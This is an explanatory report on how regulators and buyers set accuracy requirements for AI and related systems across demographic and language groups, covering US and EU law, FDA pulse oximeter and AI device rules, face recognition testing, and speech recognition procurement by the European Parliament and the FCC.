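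Congress has not changed Title VII, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. One of the largest cases about AI hiring involves about 15,000 age discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of hiring software. Neither the four-fifths rule nor the opinion covers age. Workday has asked the court to split the claims into individual suits, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Mills.

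### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required yearly impact assessments. It set no ratio or accuracy level, so it fits none of the three kinds of rule.

Colorado replaced its AI Act before the act took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights, as *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

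Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for yearly assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company could be penalized for hiding how it uses a tool, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for the tool. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI.

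### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating performance itself. It applies its strictest ordinary requirements to high-risk systems, which include AI used in education, hiring and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. Three of its articles are relevant to how well a system serves different groups.

Article 10, as adopted, requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties apply to the data rather than to the system's performance, so a developer can collect representative images of every skin type and still end up with a program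 that misses more cancers on dark skin.

Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific people or groups. The technical file that the developer keeps for regulators must also give accuracy both overall and for specific groups. A regulator could use that file to calculate a worst-group score, provided that the developer chose the right groups.

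Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". This is an absolute requirement, so equally bad performance for everyone would not satisfy it. But it applies to the system as a whole and sets no numerical minimum. A regulator might decide that a system with very poor results for one group is not accurate enough, but the wording does not explicitly require adequate accuracy for each group.

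### Four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) breaks the accuracy requirement into four choices that the Act leaves largely to developers: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what threshold to accept. Its running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

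Because melanoma is rare, recall is a better metric than overall accuracy, but developers must balance it against precision, the share of warnings that turn out to be right. Many combine recall and precision into an F-score. With equal weights, this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A melanoma detection program with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F-score of 0.72, as does one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses four melanomas in ten and the second misses one in ten. If those were the results for two groups of patients, both would meet an F-score floor of 0.7 despite the difference in missed melanomas. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that reporting each metric separately would make such choices easier to inspect, but the Act does not explicitly require it.

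Representative data are hard to obtain. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the same proportions of, say, men and women in the training and test sets. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. With less data, developers may get each proportion right separately while leaving very few Black women in the test set. When a patient has several photographs, keeping them all in the same set shows better how the program will perform on new patients, but it makes it harder to balance the types of image.

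These requirements would create a floor only if they came with a threshold, which the EU's technical standards are unlikely to set. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Once the EU has formally adopted it, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but not to set minimum acceptable scores. Standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates for so many uses. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks, but it is uncertain whether these would establish which scores are acceptable.

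In most cases developers assess their own compliance, so they will in effect set their own pass marks until a regulator or court disagrees, which could take some time. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The Commission had originally proposed December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates.

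### Face recognition

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought group-level testing of face software to prominence. It tested how well commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified 1,270 photographs of members of parliament as male or female. IBM's program had an error rate of 12.1% overall but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Across the three programs, the error rate for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, while for lighter-skinned men it never exceeded 0.8%. These figures are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying someone.

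A face recognition program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. A false match could let a stranger into someone's account, and a false non-match could lock the owner out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between demographic groups, while false non-match rates varied much less. NIST has since tested newer algorithms, so the 2019 figures do not describe the best current products.

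Some summaries of such results are parity measures. In 2022 NIST discussed dividing the highest group's false match rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If a program produces 1, 1 and 8 false matches per 100,000 comparisons for three groups, the geometric mean is 2 and the ratio is 4. The ratio is also 4 for a program that produces 80, 80 and 640, although its false match rate is 80 times higher for every group. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 also covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups. It is a testing method, so a product can be tested according to it and still do badly.

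NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, which it completed in 2025, use a fixed limit of one false match in 10,000 comparisons and call for testing across demographic groups. A limit like this works as a floor only if the tester applies it to each group's own rate. If the tester applies it to the pooled rate, it limits only the average, and a program could pass even if a small group's rate were several times the limit.

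A buyer who wants a true floor should therefore write a false-match limit for each group into the contract and use ISO/IEC 19795-10 to measure the results. Like other floors on a single kind of error, this one also needs a limit on the opposite error, which here is false non-matches in each group.

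## How medical device regulators treat patient groups

Medical device regulators often set numerical limits on error, but the limits usually apply to all patients together. The pulse oximeter, though not an AI system, is becoming an exception. It is a small sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on how far an oximeter's errors may differ between skin tones. Those limits are a parity rule, and they are still a draft. For AI devices, the FDA encourages manufacturers to report results by patient group but has no general rule setting a level that every group must reach.

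### How a pooled error limit hides a group

To test an oximeter, researchers compare its readings with the oxygen saturation of blood samples, which is the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The errors have two parts. Bias is the average error, so a device with a bias of 3 reads three percentage points too high on average. Spread is how much the errors vary around that average, expressed as a standard deviation. The usual accuracy measure, the root-mean-square error, combines them. If $r_i$ is a reading and $s_i$ is the true saturation at that moment, then over $n$ readings

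$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{spread}^2}$$

Suppose a device works well for 90% of readings but reads three points too high for the other 10%:

| | Share of readings | Bias | Spread | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 10% | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Everyone | 100% | | | 2.2 |

The pooled figure is the square root of the average squared error, $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 13 = 4.9$. The device passes a limit of 3 on the pooled error but would fail the same limit applied to each group. It would still pass the pooled limit if group B's bias were seven points. A patient in that group with a dangerously low true saturation of 85% would then typically get a reading of 92%.

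The FDA's current guidance on pulse oximeters dates from 2013 and relies on a pooled limit. It recommends testing at least 10 healthy adults, including two people or 15% of the group, whichever is more, with dark skin. Michael Lipnick, an anaesthetist at the University of California San Francisco, and colleagues describe these rules in a JAMA article, which is excerpted at length in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They point out that the guidance left "darkly pigmented" open to interpretation.

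Some devices pass the pooled limit despite working less well on dark skin. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) tested popular models on 34 healthy volunteers. Five of the 11 models had a pooled error above the 3-point limit, and nine did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, so at least four met the limit and still did worse on the darkest skin.

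Unlike some other studies, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found no clear evidence of skin-tone bias in three oximeters, although its estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small effect. Two of the three still missed the 2013 accuracy limits, mainly because of large random errors.

### The FDA's 2025 draft

The FDA's proposed replacement, the January 2025 draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends a study of at least 150 healthy volunteers. Researchers would lower the volunteers' oxygen levels under controlled conditions while taking at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements.

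Researchers would sort the volunteers into three cohorts by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. The cohorts are shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, and each must contain at least a quarter of the volunteers and supply at least 30% of the readings. Researchers would also use an instrument to calculate each person's individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin. It depends on the skin's lightness $L^*$ and yellowness $b^*$:

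$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

At least half of the darkest cohort should have an angle of −50° or lower. An oximeter then has to meet these limits:

| Measure | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in bias between any two cohorts | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
| Difference in bias across 100° of skin-tone angle | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
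| Pooled root-mean-square error | below 3 points over the whole range | below 3 points over the whole range |

Manufacturers must show that each result is statistically significant. For the pooled error, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below 3, so a measured error of 2.9 is unlikely to be enough. Uncertainty therefore counts against the manufacturer, whereas under the four-fifths rule for hiring, agencies hesitate to act on a small sample.

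A manufacturer whose device meets the limits could also state on the packaging that it performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones, and the FDA would list such devices on its website. For prescription oximeters, the FDA recommends publishing the bias, or average error, for each cohort, but the root-mean-square error, which measures total error, only for everyone together and for different oxygen levels. A doctor could therefore look up a device's average error for dark skin but not its total error.

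The FDA's draft guidance recommends that makers of oximeters already on the market collect the same evidence on skin tone, but it would not take those devices off sale. Like other FDA guidance, it would not be legally binding even when final, and manufacturers could propose another approach that meets the law.

The FDA has not yet finalized the guidance that would replace its 2013 guidance, which remains in effect. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing the new guidance a second-tier goal for fiscal year 2027, meaning it will publish the guidance if resources permit.

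### A parity rule combined with an average rule

The limits on differences in bias are a parity rule, and the limit on pooled error is an average rule. The draft sets no limit on the error within each cohort, so it has no performance floor.

Together, the two requirements imply a weak limit on each cohort's error. If each cohort supplies at least 30% of the readings and the pooled error is below 3 points, no cohort's error can exceed $3/\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 5.5 points, which is nearly twice the pooled limit.

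An oximeter can also satisfy both rules by levelling down. Suppose the cohort with the darkest skin supplies 30% of readings and has a bias of 3, the other two cohorts have a bias of 0, and the spread is 2 in all three. The pooled error is 2.6, which passes, but the 3-point difference exceeds the limit for saturations above 85%. If the manufacturer recalibrates the device to read 1.6 points too high for the two lighter cohorts, the difference falls to 1.4 and the pooled error rises to 2.9. Leaving sampling error aside, the device now passes, although it is no better for anyone with dark skin.

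The parity rule also covers only bias. If no cohort had any bias, but the spread was 4 points for the cohort with the darkest skin and 2 points for the others, the pooled error would be 2.8 points. That is under the 3-point limit, so the device would pass despite an error of 4 points for the darkest cohort. Applying the limit to each cohort separately would close both gaps and guarantee every cohort a minimum level of accuracy.

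### Small differences in bias and missed cases

A floor on root-mean-square error could still miss the harm that matters most. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid-19 patients for home use. It compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against blood samples and measured the patients' skin tone with an instrument.

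At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin. A difference this small can matter because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues measured how often the devices missed a true saturation of 92% or less by reading above 94%. The worst model did this 62.2% of the time in patients with dark skin and 26.9% of the time in patients with light skin. Across the five models, the miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark skin.

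A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings average 92.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, about 23% of readings will be above 94%. Another 1.5 points of bias would raise that share to 50%.

This did not show up in the root-mean-square error, in which Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across skin tones. All five models tended to underestimate high oxygen saturation and overestimate low saturation. Higher readings for dark skin therefore made the devices more accurate for patients with high saturation and less accurate for those with low saturation. Random error also made up most of the total error, so bias had little effect on it.

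The draft's parity limit of 1.5 points might not detect the problem either, because it is at the upper end of the differences that Martin and colleagues measured. They suggest that regulators may need stricter criteria. Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can increase skin-tone bias, so miss rates may differ in people using oximeters at home.

A floor could instead limit the share of low-oxygen cases that a device misses in each group. With a limit of 25%, for example, the worst model would fail for both dark and light skin. The floor would also need a matching limit on false alarms, which were less common in patients with dark skin.

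### Objections to the draft

Manufacturers object mainly to the size of the study. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, their trade group MDMA called 150 participants "an arbitrary distinction" based on data from a device that barely met the limits. MDMA pointed out that the draft international standard recommended 24 participants.

Lipnick and colleagues agree that 10 volunteers were too few but doubt that one number suits every device, because a more consistent oximeter needs fewer volunteers to prove its accuracy. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon run studies of 150 people, because the studies are expensive and laboratories are scarce. If prices rose or devices disappeared from the market as a result, patients could be worse off. Supporters of average rules would stress this drawback of group testing, which could harm poorer countries most.

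The draft contains a partial answer. It says the right number depends on the device, and it allows adaptive studies, in which researchers adjust the sample size as data come in. Lipnick and colleagues want the FDA to say how small such a study could be.

They also think the draft is too lax in places. Only half of the darkest cohort has to have dark skin as measured by the instrument, and that cohort can be as small as a quarter of the volunteers, so as few as 12.5% of volunteers (19 in a study of 150) might meet that criterion. The limits on differences in bias are based largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. Manufacturers are still allowed to warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and might hide differences between skin tones that would appear in patients.

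The international standard has changed in a similar way. Its previous edition required only 10 participants and did not mention skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues. The new edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, lowers the maximum pooled error, calls for more participants with a wider range of skin tones, and requires manufacturers to determine how much bias depends on pigmentation.

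### Performance goals for AI devices

Trials of AI devices often use a performance goal, a minimum score that the manufacturer and the regulator agree on before the trial begins. Setting it in advance stops the manufacturer from choosing an easy target after seeing the results. Under the strict form of this test, the device passes only if the lower confidence bound, not just the measured score, is above the goal. If a program finds 90 of 100 cancers, the lower bound is about 82%, so the program fails a goal of 85%. If it finds 900 of 1,000, the lower bound is about 88%, so the program passes.

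The performance goal in a medical device trial usually applies to the trial as a whole. It would work as a floor if every patient group had to meet it.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, and colleagues published the main trial that year. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The goals were for the system to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (recall) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others (specificity).

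The program's recall was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity was 90.7%, with an interval from 88.3% to 92.7%. Both scores were above their goals, but only specificity's lower bound was also above its goal. The program would have failed under a rule that required the lower bound for recall to reach 85%.

These goals applied to all participants together, not to each racial or age group. Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had the disease, and the program found 173 of them. (The published recall is slightly lower because it adjusts for how the researchers recruited patients.) The recall goal could not have ruled out a hypothetical split with the same total, in which the program found only 18 of 30 cases (60%) in one group and 155 of 168 (92%) in everyone else.

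Requiring each group to meet the goal would have taken a much larger trial. Even if the program had found 27 of those 30 cases, the lower bound for that group would have been only about 73%.

### Reporting results by group

The FDA's main guidance on this for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is another draft from January 2025. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups, for example by sex, age, race and ethnicity. A reviewer could find the worst-group score from those results, but the draft sets no general minimum for it. Taylor reports that finalising this guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, ahead of the oximeter guidance.

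Some binding rules also require manufacturers to measure performance in separate patient groups. The US regulation for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue requires enough test cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. Its examples include coexisting diseases and how the images were acquired, but not race or sex. Like the draft guidance, it does not require the software to reach a set level of performance in every cohort.

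Published results by patient group are uncommon for AI medical devices. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 505 of the summaries reported a clinical performance study. Of these, 145 (16% of all the devices) gave data by sex and 117 (13%) addressed age groups.

In a 2024 review of 692 devices authorised up to 2023, Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% of the FDA's public summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies. Even those summaries did not necessarily report how well the device worked for each group. The FDA may see more data than it publishes, so this figure does not measure how often manufacturers test by group. But a hospital usually cannot tell from the public record whether a device meets a performance floor for each group.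 If the FDA finds a weak result for one group, it can limit the uses on the device's label.

### The US rule on decision-support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI programs as well as paper checklists and formulas.

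Since May 1, 2025, a rule has required hospitals and other covered providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, such as a kidney function formula that adjusts the result for Black patients. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The rule sets no accuracy level and no permitted gap between groups, so it is neither a floor nor a numerical parity rule.

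The rule's focus on inputs leaves out many cases that a floor would cover. A program that reads chest scans may miss more disease in Black patients even though its only input is the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital has no specific duty under the rule to look for the problem.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The decision left the rule's duties on decision-support tools in place for race, age and disability. But federal enforcement against unintentional gaps has become less likely, because the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact also applies to the health department.

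## What buyers of speech recognition require

A buyer can set a performance floor by writing it into the contract, without waiting for a regulator. Speech recognition suits this because buyers and suppliers already share a standard measure, word error rate. The European Parliament made word error rate a pass-or-fail test when it bought live transcription for 24 languages, although the tender notice does not state the limit or whether each language had to meet it. The US government pays for captioned phone calls by the minute and, as of 2024, had no accuracy standard for them.

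### How word error rate is counted

To score a transcript, a tester compares it with a careful human transcript, called the reference, and finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other. If the program replaced $S$ words, dropped $D$ and added $I$, and the reference has $N$ words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a caller says "the patient does not take aspirin at night" and the program writes "the patient does take an aspirin at nine". The program has dropped "not", added "an" and replaced "night" with "nine". Three errors in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5%. The missing "not" reverses the meaning but counts the same as the harmless "an". Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

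The same limit on word errors is stricter in some languages than in others. The Finnish word *talossanikin* means "in my house too". If a program gets part of this word wrong, the error counts as one word out of one, while a similar error in the English phrase counts as one word out of four. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai, testers usually count wrong characters instead.

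Testers also have to decide how to combine speakers' error rates. If one person says 900 words with 5% errors and another says 100 words with 40% errors, the average of their two rates is 22.5%, but the pooled rate is 8.5% because pooling gives more weight to the person who spoke more.

### Gaps between speakers and between languages

The best-known measurement of unequal speech recognition is now dated. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The programs' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said the same short phrases, which suggested that the cause was pronunciation rather than vocabulary.

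Counted as accuracy (65% against 81%), these results would just pass a four-fifths rule, although Black speakers had nearly twice as many errors.

The average error rates also didn't show how often transcripts were unusable. At least half the words were wrong in nearly a quarter of the audio snippets from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. A buyer who cares about unusable transcripts should therefore limit their share in each group as well as the group's average error rate.

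Newer systems cover far more languages, but not equally well. In November 2025, Meta reported that its Omnilingual ASR model had a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the more than 1,600 languages it covers, which leaves about 350 at or above 10%. Among the languages with the least training audio, only 36% were below 10%. Neither percentage measures how high the error rates are in the languages that missed that threshold.

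Scores also depend heavily on what people are talking about. *Speech Recognition for Conferencing* (Amartib and Calacean) gives European Commission results for an off-the-shelf English system, whose word error rate was 5.76% on one test set and 71.81% on a set of Commissioners' names. Custom training reduced the second rate to 5.93%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 5.76% rate to a buyer whose users mostly say names, even though those users would get a rate close to 71.81%.

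### How the European Parliament chose a supplier

The Parliament opened the competition in August 2019 to get live transcripts and translations of its debates, mainly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The first round tested the companies before their products. MLLP (2020), a Valencia research group that took part, describes being judged on its experience, existing systems, staff and infrastructure. Candidates had to meet the requirements in each of these areas separately, and the Parliament then shortlisted the five with the highest total scores. MLLP met every requirement but came sixth, with 30 points out of 40.

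In September 2020, the Parliament picked three suppliers from the bids. Slator's *European Speech Translation and Interpreting Contract Selected* gives the points available:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Quality of the proposed solution | 35 |
| IT and technical support | 30 |
| Project management | 15 |
| Live demonstration | 20 |
| Price | 50 |

A group led by the Italian company Cedat85 came first, with a contract value of €1.39 million. Another group, led by the translation company Translated, came second at €1.63 million, and Microsoft's Belgian subsidiary came third at €2.24 million.

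Each of the three then had 12 months, and at most about €333,000, to build a working prototype for ten languages. The Parliament tested the prototypes in 2021. Marcin Feder, who headed its speech-to-text unit, explained the method in Slator's *European Parliament Speech Translation Contract*. The Parliament applied pass-or-fail criteria before it judged quality, which is the order that best suits a performance floor. The criteria were word error rate and delay, and all three prototypes passed. The Parliament's own language professionals then judged the quality of the output, and Cedat85's group won.

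The sources cited here do not establish whether each language had to meet the limit or only the average did. The tender notice, reproduced in Stotles' *Live Speech to Text and Machine Translation Tool for 24 Languages*, makes the minimum requirements non-negotiable but leaves them and the evaluation method to an annex. Feder gave no figure for word error rate. The EU's software portal, Interoperable Europe, describes the project as including an "acceptable word error rate", which is about as vague as the AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy.

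Even a strict limit for each language would have protected only the ten languages in the prototypes, mostly large ones such as English, French, German and Spanish. The winner added nine more in the next stage and the last five, including Maltese and Irish, in the final one. By then the Parliament had ended the other two contracts. It could still evaluate the winner's work, but it had no rival prototype if the system performed poorly in Maltese. A buyer who wants competition to help the worst-served group should include at least one difficult language in the first round.

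### The published errors in 19 languages

Elisa Di Nuovo, who worked in the Parliament unit responsible for the prototype, published a separate, unofficial check of the winning tool, *An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation* (2023). It covered 92 short speeches from 2022 in the 19 languages then available. The word error rate was about 6.4% on a set of one speech from each language. Scores for individual languages ranged from 2.5% for Slovak to 11.1% for Lithuanian, with Swedish at 10.8% and Hungarian at 9.2%.

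With a 10% limit, for example, the tool would have passed easily on average but failed in Swedish and Lithuanian. These figures are rough. The Lithuanian score is based on four speeches lasting about six minutes in all, and Greek, Dutch and Portuguese had one speech each and no separate score. In English, the rate varied from about 5% to 9% between sets of speeches.

The tool also had to detect which language someone was speaking. For Polish, the word error rate was 5.1% without this feature and 7.8% with it, although the speeches may have differed. In one French speech, the tool transcribed a few words as if they were in other languages, and the translation turned them into nonsense. A test with the language set by hand would miss such failures, which matter most to people who switch languages or have an accent that the detector mistakes for another language.

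Di Nuovo also asked people to mark errors in some of the transcripts and translations. Higher scores in the last column mean more or worse errors:

| Original language | Word error rate | Human error score |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 2.8% | 40.8 |
| Italian | 3.2% | 24.5 |
| Spanish | 4.9% | 17.3 |
| French | 8.9% | 24.7 |
| English | 9.0% | 25.3 |

Romanian had the lowest word error rate but the worst human score, partly because the tool often broke sentences in the wrong place and word error rate ignores punctuation. Different people marked different languages, so part of the difference in human scores could come from the markers. However, one marker, a native speaker of Romanian and Italian, marked five languages and also put Romanian last. Three speeches per language are too few to show that Romanian users were the worst served, but the results do show that a transcript could meet a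 contract's requirement for word error rate and still be hard for readers to follow.

### What became of the Parliament's tool

The supplier delivered all 24 languages by November 2023. *The Relevance, Usability and Acceptance of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Toader, 2026) reports that users in the 2023 pilot rated the service 3.78 out of 5. The published result has no breakdown by language, so English users could have rated the service highly and Maltese users poorly.

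The Parliament's live service now runs on LinTO, an open-source platform, and uses Microsoft's software for the translations. Dragoș-Lucian Ciobanu, who heads the speech-to-text unit, told Toader that the Parliament still doesn't use the service in plenary sessions, because an error could reverse what a politician said before anyone could correct it. For the official record of those sessions, staff correct automatic transcripts in a separate program before publication.

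Ciobanu's account also shows how a small team divides its effort when no language has a guaranteed minimum. English gets the most attention because most events covered are in English, and French and German come next. Commercial suppliers offer almost nothing for Maltese and Irish, so the unit gives those languages special attention. Romanian gets less attention but had one of the lowest error rates in a general check. Ciobanu suggests that this is partly because Romanian politicians speak formal, standard Romanian in Parliament. Romanian's low error rate would be a poor guide to how well the software understands a caller with a strong regional accent.

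Testing has also been difficult. For some private events, data protection rules prevented the unit from keeping transcripts, so it could check them only as they appeared on screen. The unit planned to have all 24 language departments check the error rate and delay at one public committee meeting, but this would take a lot of staff time. A buyer who sets a limit for each language therefore needs permission to keep recordings, and people to transcribe them, before the service starts.

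### US captioned telephones

Captioned telephones show people with hearing loss the other person's words as text. A fund overseen by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays companies to provide the captions, which may come from a human assistant or from software alone.

The FCC consulted in 2021 on measurable standards for the accuracy and delay of telephone captions. There were still none three years later, according to MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), although the captioning service had existed since 2004. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, convened the working group of caption companies, researchers and advocates for deaf people that produced the report. The group recommended using word error rate until researchers find a measure that matches users' judgements more closely, gives the same result when repeated and does not vary with the topic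 of the call.

The group agreed unanimously that any future thresholds should apply equally to software and human captioners. That would stop the FCC from accepting worse captions because they are cheaper. But thresholds for average caption quality wouldn't protect people whose callers have unfamiliar accents.

Choosing the groups is unusually hard here because the person who needs the captions is not the person speaking. A deaf woman with a standard American accent may get poor captions whenever her Scottish brother calls. Sorting results by registered users' accents would miss this problem, so testers have to sort them by the accents of the people those users talk to.

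MITRE's group also warned that captions good enough to give deaf callers an equivalent phone service may not yet be possible. It advised the FCC to distinguish between what is feasible and what users need, and to keep reviewing the standard. Some people could be unable to follow a call if the FCC based its floor only on what is feasible, but if it considered only need, there might be no company that could meet the floor and be paid to provide the service.

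In January 2026, the FCC adopted a new consultation on automatic transcription (Federal Register, 2026). It deals mainly with IP Relay, a related service in which a user types and the other person hears speech. The FCC asks whether IP Relay needs quality measures, whether every provider should have to offer a human assistant, and whether human help is essential for "specific customer segments". Answering the last question would require separate results for different groups of users and callers.

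Companies that caption calls receive $1.40 a minute for captions made with human help, plus a possible supplement, and $1.05 a minute for captions made by software alone. Neither rate depends on accuracy, so a company earns as much for a minute with 30% of the words wrong as for a minute with 3% wrong.

### Weighted scores and pass marks

Many tenders add up points for different qualities and choose the bid with the highest total. This lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. In an invented example, a city wants automatic transcripts of calls in four languages and weights each language by its share of calls:

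| Language | Weight | Supplier A's word error rate | Supplier B's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 4% | 12% |
| Spanish | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| Vietnamese | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| Somali | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 7.7% | 12.9% |

Supplier A wins easily, although its software gets more than a third of the words wrong in Somali. It would still win if the software got 86% of them wrong. A would also win with equal weights, since its simple average error rate is 12.5% and B's is 13.5%.

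In general, if the weights of two languages are $v_i$ and $v_j$, a supplier can make up for $\Delta$ extra points of error in language $i$ by cutting the error in language $j$ by

$$\frac{v_i}{v_j}\,\Delta$$

Here, a supplier can offset ten extra points of error in Somali by cutting error in English by only two points, so suppliers will spend their money on English.

Price can have the same effect. A common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks and the others proportionally fewer. With the Parliament's 50 points for price and the contract values above, Cedat85's group would have scored 50 and Microsoft 31. That 19-point lead is almost as large as the maximum score for the live demonstration. The Parliament may have used a different formula, but any tender that adds price and quality scores together lets a lower price partly offset lower quality.

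A pass mark for each language prevents these trade-offs. If the city rejects any supplier with a word error rate above 20% in any of the four languages, A is disqualified, however cheap it is and however accurate it is in the other languages. A can qualify only by lowering its error rate in Somali to 20% or less.

The pass mark leaves English speakers with three times as many errors from B as they would have had from A. The city could avoid this by buying the first three languages from A and Somali from B. If it needs a single supplier, it can publish the pass mark early enough for A to improve, or pay for prototypes as the Parliament did.

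### What a usable accent clause contains

A usable contract clause for a telephone service might read: "For each accent group listed in the annex, the word error rate shall not exceed 15%, and captions shall appear within three seconds, on test calls chosen by the buyer." A clause promising that the software "supports all accents" gives the buyer almost nothing to enforce.

The 15% figure is only an example. A buyer could set a limit based on the kinds of mistake that would harm callers, then run a trial to find out whether any supplier can meet it. The limit on errors needs a limit on delay alongside it, because software can often improve a transcript by waiting for more of the sentence. Ciobanu says users with disabilities expect a maximum delay of three seconds, including the time for translation.

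The annex should name the accents and explain how testers assign speakers to them, for example by where people grew up and their first language. It should also require recordings made in real conditions of use. For a phone line, that means ordinary calls with background noise, hesitations, local names and changes of language. Testers should switch on automatic language detection if the service will use it. The supplier must not have trained its software on these recordings.

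The scoring rules need the same care. Di Nuovo had two native speakers correct each reference transcript and a third settle disagreements, which is a sensible model for a contract. The annex should also specify whether "10" and "ten" count as the same word, and whether the tester pools all the words in a group or averages the error rates of its speakers. For a medical or emergency line, it could add a separate limit on errors in negatives, numbers and names, because these errors can do harm even when the overall error rate is low.

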